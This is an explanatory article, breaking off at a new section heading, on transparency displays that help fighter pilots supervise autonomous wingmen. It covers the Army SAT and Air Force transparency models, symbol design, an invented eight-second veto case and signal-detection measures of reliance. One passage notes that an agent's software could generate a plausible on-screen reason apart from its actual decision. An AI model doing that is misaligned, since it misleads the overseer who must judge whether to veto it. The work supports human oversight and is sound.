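# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency for pilots supervising autonomous aircraft

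## Pilots as supervisors of autonomous aircraft

Situation-awareness-based agent transparency is an approach to designing the displays people use to supervise agents, meaning software that plans or acts for itself. The approach comes from human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, and researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory named it in 2014. In aviation, an agent usually flies an uncrewed aircraft or assigns tasks to several. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defined transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

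A fighter or helicopter pilot who supervises uncrewed aircraft sets a task, such as searching a stretch of coast, and the agent works out the headings, speeds and manoeuvres. The pilot then mostly watches, but can accept, change or veto a course of action that the agent proposes or begins. Military Times (2026), reporting on an exercise with an F-22 fighter and a drone, described such teaming as a way for pilots to delegate tactical tasks while retaining command authority. If an operator could override an action but lets it run, Chen and colleagues treat that as acceptance.

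Pilots do all of this while flying another aircraft, often alone. Michael Atwood, a vice president at the drone maker General Atomics, once flew in a jet with a tablet for directing drones. He recalled that it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone work its weapons and think about a second aircraft somewhere else, in a remark quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, thought touch screens might be the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final design.

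### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme in December 2026

An uncrewed wingman is an autonomous aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter. The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), and on June 17, 2026 it awarded production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the service wants at least 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually around 1,000, which would fly themselves with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany.

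The Air Force is buying the software that flies these aircraft separately from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies may compete to supply it, three of them already hold funded options, and the service plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. All six must follow a government-owned architecture so that the service can update the software quickly and move it between types of aircraft. This flexibility makes the display designer's job harder, because an update may change how reliable the agent is and where it fails. What a pilot has learned about the agent's strengths could then go out of date without any visible change in the cockpit. The software has already changed during testing. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, the type stopped flying for about six weeks and returned with a software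 fix.

F-22 pilots, who fly alone, are due to be the first to control Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) from the air. They practised first with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in, and in October 2025 an F-22 pilot commanded one by tablet over a Nevada test range. In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA designs without controlling them. An F-22 pilot first controlled a CCA in flight in early October 2026. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The drone's autonomy software turned those directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

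Planners expect each pilot to supervise several drones, which is much harder than supervising one. From 2022, Air Force leaders spoke of two to five drones per fighter, with two the most likely number. In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said testing and simulation pointed to more drones per fighter than expected, though the exact figure was classified. On the same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive said an F-35 could already control up to eight. Both remarks appear in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Published proposals now range from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per fighter, and Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force currently expects one person to manage.

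Senior officers also differ on whether pilots can cope. Kunkel said that fairly simple autonomy had cut workload enough for pilots to use the drones very effectively. But Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, said on December 1, 2026, at the I/ITSEC conference on military training and simulation, that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time, and that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Both statements are officials' judgements, not measurements. They may be compatible, since Kunkel was talking about using the drones and Cropsey mainly about the volume of sensor data coming back.

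Cropsey's model for a solution was the mobile phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. The comparison is good up to a point, but a supervising pilot has to decide, with lives at stake, whether the aircraft has just made a mistake, and phone owners seldom face a decision like that. An interface that shows only a button to approve the plan doesn't give the pilot the information needed to decide.

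### Situation awareness and workload

What the pilot needs in order to decide is situation awareness. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, whose 1995 theory Chen and colleagues took as their starting point. Endsley described situation awareness as a state of knowledge about a changing environment, and divided it into three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the basic elements of the situation.
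2. Comprehension: understanding what those elements mean when taken together.
3. Projection: using that understanding to foresee what will happen in the near term.

Suppose a pilot has sent an uncrewed wingman north to look for a ship, and it turns west. A pilot who notices the turn and the wingman's remaining fuel has reached the first level of situation awareness. At the second level, the pilot understands that the wingman is avoiding a radar that came on a minute ago. At the third, the pilot works out that the detour will bring the wingman to the search area four minutes late, with enough fuel for only one pass. The pilot needs all three levels to judge sensibly whether to allow the turn. A pilot who stops at the first level sees only that the wingman has departed from its orders, and may call it back into the radar's coverage.

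Endsley's three levels describe the operator's situation awareness, and each level builds on the one before. The SAT model in the 2014 Army report is based on the same three-part structure, but it describes what an agent should display.

Workload is the mental demand of a task, and researchers either ask operators to rate it or infer it from their performance and bodily signs. Chen and colleagues expected a more transparent display to raise workload because the operator has more to read and process. They also saw ways to offset part of the increase. If the agent calculates and displays the chance of success, the pilot no longer has to estimate it, and a well-integrated graphic may take less effort to read than the same facts scattered over a panel. In the example above, a line on the map marked with an arrival time and a fuel state would spare the pilot most of the work of projection. Only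 experiments can show whether these reductions outweigh the effort of reading the added information.

### Accepting and overriding advice

Good situation awareness helps the supervising pilot decide whether to go along with the agent or overrule it. Trust also influences this decision but does not determine it. Trust is an attitude, the pilot's confidence in the agent, and differs from reliance, which is how the pilot acts on the agent's advice. A pilot who distrusts an agent may still accept its plan because there is no time to think of another.

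John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 review of trust in automation underlies much of the Army work, argued that an operator's trust depends on the automation's purpose, process and performance. Purpose is whether the automation is doing the job its designer intended it for. Process is whether its way of working suits the task. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. A pilot might know, for instance, that a drone's target recognition works well over open water but poorly over a harbour, and trust it less there.

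Whether it was right to rely on the agent depends on whether the agent was correct. Chen and colleagues list the possibilities in a five-row decision table, given here with their terms for each result.

| Agent's advice | What the operator does | Result | State of trust | Name in signal detection theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Right | Overrides it and makes a wrong change | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
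| Wrong | Overrides it and makes the right change | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it and makes a wrong change | Error | Error | Error |

The terms in the last column come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is the agent being right, so a "false alarm" means that the operator accepted bad advice, not that a warning sounded in the cockpit.

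Misuse takes two forms. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. Disuse tends to develop when a system raises so many false alarms that operators start to ignore its alerts, even when they are right.

The fifth row is easy to overlook because ordinary signal detection theory has only four outcomes. For example, an agent might assign a strike to a wingman with too little fuel. The pilot notices and rejects the plan, but picks another wingman that lacks the right sensor. The pilot was right to doubt the agent, but the mission still fails. An experimenter who counts every refusal of bad advice as a success will count this case too, and so overestimate how much the display helps. The row also separates showing the pilot that a plan is bad from showing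 which plan would be better. A display could do the first well and still leave the pilot to guess at the second.

### Why more trust is the wrong target

Chen and colleagues, the Army researchers, wanted trust to be high when the agent is perfectly reliable, moderate when it is somewhat unreliable and low when it is unreliable. Lee and See call this match calibrated trust. It differs from the aim of building trust, which people who want to see autonomous aircraft in service often talk about. Chen and colleagues wrote that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency," and that a display which reveals an unreliable agent should make people trust it less. The corresponding behaviour is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

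A display that makes pilots trust the agent more may therefore do harm. If the agent is often wrong and pilots accept more of its proposals, they will accept more correct proposals but also more incorrect ones (misuse). Designers cannot tell from an average trust rating whether the extra correct acceptances outweigh the extra misuse.

Matching trust to the agent's overall reliability is not enough either. If an agent gives right advice 80 times in 100, a pilot who accepts everything makes 80 good decisions and has 20 cases of misuse. Another pilot, who knows the agent's record but cannot tell good proposals from bad, might accept 80 per cent of its advice. On average, this pilot accepts 64 of the 80 right proposals and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Even if the pilot finds the proper alternative for all four of the wrong proposals rejected, that makes only 68 good decisions, fewer than with blind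 acceptance. Moderate trust improves on blind acceptance only when the pilot can tell which proposals to doubt. Researchers therefore measure how well operators tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity, or d′) separately from their general tendency to accept or reject it (response bias, or c).

A pilot's tendency to accept or reject advice still matters, because wrongly rejecting advice and wrongly accepting it rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a sound search route may waste a few minutes, whereas accepting a wrong identification may lead to a missile hitting a friendly aircraft. A pilot who cannot tell good advice from bad does better to lean towards accepting search routes and checking identifications.

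Training supplies part of what the pilot needs. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued in July 2026 for giving operators experience with CCAs in simulators and exercises. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). With enough simulator hours, a pilot can learn how often the agent fails and in what conditions, at least until the next software update. But the pilot can't know from training whether the proposal now on the screen is a bad one, and has to judge that from the display or from whatever they can see and work out unaided.

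The pilot has very little time to read the display's explanations. If each of eight wingmen makes one proposal a minute, and the pilot needs five seconds to read each explanation, reading takes 40 seconds of every minute. Cutting the reading time to two seconds per explanation reduces the total to 16 seconds, which is still a lot for someone who is also flying a fighter. Anyone designing or evaluating such a display must therefore ask whether each item is worth the time it takes to read.

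## What the Army and Air Force models say an agent should show

Designers who must justify the reading time of every item on a display can start from two lists of candidate items, which US military researchers published about a year apart. Joseph Lyons, of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, presented one in 2013. Chen and colleagues published the Army's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in April 2014 and cited the Air Force work as one of their influences. The Army model is simpler.

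### The three levels of the SAT model

The SAT model sorts information about the agent into three levels, and a designer can treat each as a layer of the display:

- **Action layer (SAT Level 1):** the agent's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. For an uncrewed aircraft this includes position, fuel, the present task and the intended route.
- **Reasoning layer (SAT Level 2):** why the agent chose that action, and which constraints and affordances it weighed. A constraint, such as a no-fly zone, limits what the agent can do. An affordance, such as a clear line of sight, helps it.
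- **Projection layer (SAT Level 3):** what the agent expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the forecast is.

The model bases its three layers on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The action layer supports perception, the reasoning layer supports comprehension, and the projection layer supports projection.

The model also draws on the beliefs-desires-intentions account of agents, which Rao and Georgeff described in 1995. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it pursues, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, put desires and intentions in the action layer and beliefs in the reasoning layer. The distinction matters because an agent can reason correctly from a false belief. A wingman working from an hour-old weather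 report may pick the best route for weather that has since changed. Its goal and route would look sensible on the map, and the pilot could discover the old report only in the reasoning layer.

The third source is Lee's account of purpose, process and performance. In a 2012 talk, Lee proposed that displays should show all three, along with their history, in a simplified form such as a single graphic. Chen and colleagues put the agent's purpose, planning and current performance mainly in the action layer, and listed its past performance under both reasoning and projection. A record of missed radars, for example, could explain why the agent chose a different aircraft and also help the pilot judge how far to believe the agent's forecast. The layers therefore overlap, and two experiments described as tests of "Level 2" may have shown people different things. Comparing them requires checking what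 was on the screen in each.

Readers of the model often overlook that its levels, unlike Endsley's, need not be cumulative. Chen and colleagues wrote that the levels of transparency "are simply different aspects", and that an operator may not need all of them. They suggested that an operator short of time, for instance, might manage with action and projection alone. The Army's later experiments on its Autonomous Squad Member robot and its IMPACT planner, both described below, make this easy to forget because they added the levels in order, so none of their displays combined action and projection without reasoning.

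The rise in workload that Chen and colleagues expected depends on the format of the information as well as the amount. If a pilot has to open a menu to find an aircraft's range and endurance, the pilot has to remember the numbers after the menu closes. Chen and colleagues preferred to show how well each aircraft suits the plan by changing the size of its icon, so that the pilot has nothing to memorise. An experiment that finds no increase in workload has tested only one way of displaying a layer, and a clumsier display of the same facts might give a different result.

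### An invented case: eight seconds to veto

Suppose a fighter pilot has two uncrewed wingmen patrolling ahead of a surveillance aircraft. Wingman Two detects a radar emission and proposes to leave its patrol to investigate. It will turn in eight seconds unless the pilot vetoes the move. A display that put all three layers into words might read as follows.

| Layer | Message | Words | Reading time |
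|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Leaving patrol to investigate radar emission. | 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| Reasoning | Signal matches mobile missile radar missing from map. Wingman Two is nearest with suitable sensor. Route avoids known missile zones. | 20 | 5 seconds |
| Projection | Likely to locate radar. Patrol area uncovered for 9–14 minutes. | 10 | 2.5 seconds |

The reading times are based on four words a second, about the pace of ordinary silent reading. At that pace, the pilot needs nine seconds to read the whole message but has only eight. The pilot also needs time to think and reach for a control.

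If the pilot sees only the action line, he or she knows that an aircraft is about to leave the patrol but has little basis for judging whether it should. The reasoning gives the pilot something to check. Perhaps another flight reported the same radar by radio ten minutes ago and is already dealing with it. The display would then be accurate, but the trip would be unnecessary for a reason that only the pilot knows.

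The projection matters if the surveillance aircraft will enter the patrol area in 12 minutes. If the agent displayed only its best estimate, that the escort will return in 11 minutes, the plan would look safe. The range of 9 to 14 minutes shows that the surveillance aircraft may arrive before its escort returns.

### The Air Force model

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, began from a complaint that earlier researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, as an explanation of odd behaviour or a figure for reliability. Lyons wrote about robots, but used the word for any system that has to act for itself in a changing and uncertain environment. The model calls for four kinds of information about the agent and its surroundings:

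- **Intent:** why its designers built it, and the broad rules it follows. If an agent can override an order, the operator should know in advance that this may happen, and when and why.
- **Task:** what the agent is doing now, how far it has got, how capable it is in present conditions, and what errors it has made. Lyons gave the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. An operator who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it is on its way back to base will suspect a fault.
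- **Analysis:** how the agent gets from data to decisions. An operator who knows that it combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take more control on learning that an enemy has tampered with the sensors.
- **Environment:** the terrain, weather, threats and time limits that the agent has detected. If hostile fire drives an aircraft higher, and its sensors work less well up there, the operator should rely on its reports less.

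Most of this would fit into the SAT model's action and reasoning layers. But Lyons didn't give predicted outcomes a separate heading, so a designer working only from this list could easily leave out how long the patrol area will be uncovered.

Lyons then added two kinds of information that the 2014 Army model lacks. A teamwork model shows which tasks belong to the agent and which to the operator, and how much autonomy the agent currently has. A human-state model shows the workload, emotions and fatigue that the agent has detected in the operator. An agent that detected overload might recommend taking on more of the work until the operator recovered. Lyons pointed to car systems that warn a tired driver or take control. In a fighter, a false reading could give the agent more authority at the wrong moment, so the pilot would have to supervise the agent's judgement of the pilot's state as well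 as its flying.

Wingman Two's 36-word message is incomplete by the standard of the teamwork model. It leaves out what happens if the pilot does nothing. In this case Wingman Two proceeds unless the pilot vetoes the plan, so a pilot who assumes it will wait for approval will lose half the patrol without having decided anything. The display needs a countdown and a label such as "Goes unless vetoed". A designer who filled in only the three SAT levels could miss this.

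Lyons also relied on training for much of an agent's transparency. Pilots can learn an agent's purpose and its method of analysis before they fly, so the screen can be kept for current information. If pilots have learned that Wingman Two never plans a route through a known missile zone, the display can omit the last five words of the reasoning line, which saves more than a second. Those words would be needed again if a software update changed the rule.

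Lyons emphasized training, and so advised caution about the results of the many studies in which novices work with a robot for a short time. Deep knowledge of a system could change how people see it and rely on it. The same caution applies to much of the research on the SAT model, including the Army's IMPACT experiments, which used college students.

Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, turned the model into suggestions for displays meant to give operator and machine shared intent and shared awareness. They thought the most important moment for sharing intent in military work might be when a machine departs from its plan. They proposed a quick spoken report for cases where a vehicle is not where the operator expects it. The report would cover when and why the mission changed, and what the change did or did not achieve. The operator could then ask for details,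 as a commanding officer does after a short debrief. Speech may suit a pilot whose eyes are busy, though it competes with the radio and takes longer than silent reading.

For routine supervision, Lyons and Havig suggested a diagram of the task that marks the current step and could also show who is responsible for each step. They also wanted a board showing each vehicle's health, modelled on hospital status boards, with the most important facts most prominent. If a vehicle's signal drops out, the map could show the area where it might be, calculated from its earlier waypoints. Much of their paper concerns a robot's appearance, gaze and expressions of emotion, which matter little to a pilot who mostly sees a wingman as a symbol on a map.

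Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, later argued that designers and testers need the same shared awareness and intent as users. Testers can check whether the reason on the screen actually determined the agent's choice, which a pilot with eight seconds cannot do. If the software generates a plausible reason separately from its decision, that reason would fill the reasoning layer but could still mislead the pilot.

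### The 2018 revision

The Army researchers came to think their first model was too static for agents that learn and replan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues, 2018) presents a revised model, the Dynamic SAT model, which draws on Lyons's teamwork model. It treats transparency as continuing throughout a mission and running in both directions between the human and the agent.

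The process is continuous because an agent's plan, reasoning and projections affect one another. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrated this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. When it chooses to go to the tree first, that choice determines which obstacles matter and which arrival it forecasts. An obstruction on the way changes the forecast. Later, the vehicle gets stuck in mud on its way to the sign. Because this doesn't match its forecast, it chooses a new goal of getting out, which changes its reasoning and projections.

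They still called the three levels independent, meaning that a display can show one level without another. But their contents are linked, so a change in one can make the others out of date. Suppose the radar stops transmitting three seconds into the pilot's eight. Wingman Two now has less to search for, and "Likely to locate radar" may no longer be true. If the display updates the map but not the forecast, the pilot will approve a plan based on stale information. But text that changes while someone is reading it takes longer to read. The 2018 paper doesn't set a rule for when to refresh, so the designer has to choose one.

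The two-way part lets the operator change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, an agent bases its plan on three constraints, and an operator who knows that the third doesn't matter tells it to consider only the other two. Chen and colleagues had already said in 2014 that an interface should let operators change the agent's assumptions and compare solutions in a "what if" mode, but the three levels didn't include the operator's input to the agent.

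With Wingman Two, the pilot might allow the trip on condition that the aircraft returns within nine minutes. The agent would recalculate and perhaps display "Unlikely to locate radar", and the pilot could then veto the trip for that reason. To fit into eight seconds, this exchange would need a single button for the time limit, and probably a countdown that pauses during the recalculation. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggested adding a chat box to their simulation, and noted that it would require either extensive training or an agent that reads natural language well. Software handles language much better now than in 2018, but a pilot would still need time to compose the request and take in the answer.

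The paper offers the two-way model as a basis for future research, and the experiments it reviews mostly tested information flowing from the agent to the person. Jessie Chen, the lead researcher, said in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) that two-way transparency is conceptually simple but "can be quite challenging to implement in real time". The designer has to support it without overwhelming the operator. A year later, Michael Barnes, who had worked on both Army models, and his colleagues still listed achieving a natural rhythm of "pushing and pulling information" among the challenges in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*.

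The table compares the three models from a designer's point of view.

| Model | What it adds | What it leaves to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| SAT model, 2014 (Chen and colleagues) | Three layers for the agent's action, reasoning and projection, with uncertainty as part of projection | Which layers to show and in how much detail; how to offset the added workload |
| Air Force model, 2013–14 (Lyons; Lyons and Havig) | The agent's purpose and general rules; the division of work; the operator's state; training as a way to deliver some of the information | How to show forecasts; what to leave to training; how to detect the operator's state reliably |
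| Dynamic SAT model, 2018 (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues) | Links between the layers as the mission changes; the operator's replies to the agent | When to refresh each layer; how a busy pilot can reply; what happens to a deadline during the exchange |

All three list what an operator may need to know. None sets a limit on reading time or ranks the items by importance.

### Turning the layers into symbols

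Symbols can replace many of the words. Much of the Army work uses ecological interface design, an approach that Rasmussen and Vicente developed for complex systems such as industrial plants. The designer identifies the properties that matter in the work, including abstract ones such as suitability for a task, and represents each with an easily seen feature, such as the thickness of a line. *Displaying Information to Support Transparency for Autonomous Platforms* (Selkowitz, Larios and colleagues, 2017) recommends combining this approach with integrated displays and pre-attentive cues. Pre-attentive cues are features, such as size and hue, that people register before they deliberately look at anything.

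Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, applied ecological interface design to teams of uncrewed vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe one of their displays, in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it could reach the target and more opaque the better equipped it is for the task. If the largest icon is faint and the agent has chosen a smaller, solid one, the operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the vehicle that would arrive first. On the fighter pilot's map, a large, solid icon for Wingman Two would replace the text "Wingman Two is nearest with suitable sensor", which takes nearly two seconds to read.

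Kilgore and Voshell showed fuel in a similar way, using a grid of blocks to represent the whole tank. Colours mark the fuel each planned task will use, grey blocks mark the reserve, and a red line marks the level at which the aircraft has to refuel. When the agent proposes a new task, its blocks appear in the grid, and any that fall below the line turn red, so the pilot can see without subtracting that the plan uses too much fuel.

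#### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Soldiers who may come under fire can't study a screen, so the Army researchers gave it an "at-a-glance" panel of icons. One icon shows the robot's current goal or plan. Another shows its top motivator, the consideration that most influenced the plan, such as saving time or conserving resources. A third shows the predicted outcome, with small squares beside it for predicted resource losses. A solid square means the loss is certain, and a faded square means it is possible. According to Cha and colleagues, a battery symbol with one square of each kind means the robot will lose one level of energy and may lose a second.

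The squares show a range without numbers, and the same idea would suit Wingman Two. A clock face could show a solid band up to 9 minutes and a faded band from 9 to 14. If the clock also marked the surveillance aircraft's arrival at 12 minutes, the mark would fall in the faded band, and the pilot would see the risk without comparing figures.

The panel is quick to read because it omits detail. It shows the strongest motivator but not how strongly the robot weighed it against the others, and Cha and colleagues suggested letting users call up the underlying logic. A later version of the display added a second row of icons for this, such as "squad lying down" or "energy consumption". These icons help an operator notice when the robot has misread a situation. In one experiment, the robot sometimes mistook soldiers crawling under an obstacle for soldiers taking cover from fire, and a teammate could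 spot that error only by knowing how the robot had interpreted the scene.

#### IMPACT

The IMPACT project studied a less hurried task, in which an operator chooses between plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Participants had two minutes per trial, and the display could hold more detail. In the second experiment, it had four vertical scales, for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each scale has one circle for plan A and another for plan B, and a higher circle means a better result. The scales run from left to right in order of importance, and less important factors have narrower scales. This layout shows the agent's priorities, which belong to the reasoning layer, and the height of the circles shows its projections. A hollow circle means that the agent is uncertain, and yellow text at the same level gives the cause.

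This direct comparison replaced an earlier layout that stacked one pie chart above another and forced people to compare the plans feature by feature. Participants in the first experiment had also made little use of the map, so the researchers added more information to it. The results of the two experiments are harder to compare because the drawings changed along with the layers.

#### One symbol, several meanings

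The Army researchers and their contractors have not used icon size and opacity consistently. In Kilgore and Voshell's display, a large icon means a vehicle that can arrive soon. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that a large icon should mean a vehicle well suited to the plan, and in the second IMPACT experiment it meant a fast one. A faded icon means a poorly equipped vehicle in Kilgore and Voshell's display, but in IMPACT it meant that the agent was uncertain about the vehicle's capabilities or timing. Early plans for the Autonomous Squad Member listed greater opacity as a sign of uncertainty, but the robot's final display used the reverse.

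Each code works well enough by itself, but pilots can confuse the codes when they move between displays or when one cockpit shows agents from different suppliers. The second case could arise if the Air Force buys its autonomy software from more than one company. A pilot might think a faded wingman has the wrong sensor when the agent is actually unsure of its position. The Air Force would do better to define each visual cue in its common architecture than to leave the meaning to each supplier.

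A designer can also pack too much into one symbol. An icon by de Visser and colleagues uses panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues thought it had too many combinations to remember, some of them nearly identical. Splitting the information across several simple symbols may make it quicker to read.

#### Drawing uncertainty

Uncertainty is the hardest part of the projection layer to display. Chen and colleagues found the literature "anything but clear" about the best method, but drew some general advice from it. They recommended ranges or confidence limits over numerical probabilities alone, and graphics over numbers when an operator has to compare uncertainties. They also recommended training operators on the display, especially for extreme values. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it cuts the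 chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100.

Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz that supports the preference for pictures. Participants judged whether an icon stood for something hostile or friendly, and the researchers showed uncertainty by degrading the image. Participants did better with the degraded icons alone than with icons that had a probability attached.

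Chen and colleagues also advised presenting military outcomes as chances of success rather than failure, because people take more risks when they think in terms of losses. This advice needs care in a veto display, where "Likely to locate radar" may encourage the pilot to let the aircraft proceed and "May fail to locate radar" may encourage a veto, even though both describe the same forecast. Experiments testing whether the projection layer improves judgement should keep the framing constant when adding it, or they may measure the effect of the wording.

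Symbols work best for reasons that designers foresaw, such as a missile zone, a low battery or a missing sensor, but an unforeseen reason still needs words. For Wingman Two, a dashed line on the map could show the proposed detour, the size and opacity of the icons could indicate why that aircraft was chosen, and the clock could show the gap in the patrol. The text might then shrink to "Missile radar, not on map", which takes a little over a second to read. The pilot would have the rest of the eight seconds to look at the symbols, recall what they mean and decide.

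## How to measure whether a display improves reliance

To find out whether a display such as Wingman Two's improves reliance, an evaluator asks operators to work with an agent that is sometimes wrong and records what they accept and reject. The evaluator has to know which recommendations are right, so most of this testing happens in simulators. Six things are worth recording, in this order of importance:

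1. Correct acceptances, as a share of all right recommendations
2. Correct rejections, as a share of all wrong recommendations
3. Decision time
4. Workload
5. Situation awareness
6. Trust

The first measure is whether people accept or reject the agent's recommendations, because this shows whether they make good decisions. Decision time and workload show how long those decisions take and how much effort they require. Situation awareness may help explain the decisions.

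When the agent goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes an action, letting the action run counts as acceptance, so a pilot who never looks at the display will score 100 per cent for correct acceptances. The evaluator therefore also needs to know whether the pilot noticed each proposal.

Reliance is also hard to measure because people may agree with the agent without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first choice already matched the advice. Researchers can address this by asking for a choice before they show the advice, but a pilot with eight seconds has no time to decide twice. A more practical method is to give the same pilots similar missions without the agent and measure how often they choose well.

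### Sensitivity and bias

Sensitivity and response bias both come from two rates: H, the rate of accepting right advice, and F, the rate of accepting wrong advice.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

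Signal detection theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. If both sets follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves. The operator accepts any recommendation that seems sounder than some threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the operator leans towards accepting. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can move the threshold to suit the payoffs.

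The pilot described earlier accepts 80 per cent of all advice and cannot tell good advice from bad. H and F are both 0.8, so d′ is 0 and c is −0.84.

The formulas fail when an operator accepts all or none of the recommendations of one kind (correct or wrong), because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. An operator who rejects all of 10 wrong recommendations then gets an F of 0.05, and one who rejects all of 20 gets 0.025. That difference alone raises d′ by about 0.3, so each display should be tested with the same number of wrong recommendations.

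Evaluators should also check which event a study treats as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to people who check an AI's work. Treating the error as the signal, which is natural in a checking task, leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

### An invented comparison of two displays

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. There are only two plans each time, so an operator who rejects the wrong plan picks the right one, and F is 1 minus the rate of correct rejection. Some counts in the table are fractions because they are averages over many operators.

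| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70.4 of 80 (H = 0.88) | 73.6 of 80 (H = 0.92) |
| Right advice rejected | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 11 of 20 (0.55) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 (F = 0.40) | 9 (F = 0.45) |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Response bias, c | −0.46 | −0.64 |

Display B scores better than display A on accuracy and sensitivity. Per hundred recommendations, operators using B reject 3.2 fewer right ones but accept one more wrong one. B is therefore worse if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. B is probably better when the agent is proposing search routes, but A is almost certainly better when the agent is identifying targets.

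Just over half of B's gain in accuracy comes from the change in bias. If operators kept A's sensitivity of 1.43 and adopted B's bias of −0.64, their accuracy would be 83.6 per cent. An evaluator could produce that part of the gain by telling operators to accept more advice.

The break-even figure of 3.2 also depends on how reliable the agent is. If a software update leaves the agent right only half the time, and operators still accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, then Display B leads them to accept 2 more right recommendations and 2.5 more wrong ones per hundred. Display B is then worse even if rejecting right advice is as harmful as accepting wrong advice.

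A leaning towards acceptance isn't a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the person is more accurate. If k is the cost of an accepted error divided by the cost of a rejected good recommendation, the best bias for an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time is

c = ln(k × 20/80) / d′

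If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally harmful, the best bias with display A is −0.97, so operators should have accepted more often than they did. If wrongly accepting is four times as harmful, the best bias is 0, and operators accept too readily with both displays. The evaluator has to settle how harmful each mistake is with people who know the mission before saying which display is better.

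Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment where 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from a "Recommender" that was right 80 per cent of the time. A more transparent display raised correct acceptances from 0.88 to 0.92, but it also moved the bias from −0.30 to −0.48, a stronger leaning towards acceptance. It did not reliably change sensitivity or correct rejections. The display would have looked like a success if only correct acceptances had been recorded. The team's pooled results, described below, show the same shift in bias.

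F doesn't include cases where a pilot rejects one bad plan and picks another bad one. Pilots usually have more than two options, so the evaluator should count these cases too.

### Enough wrong recommendations

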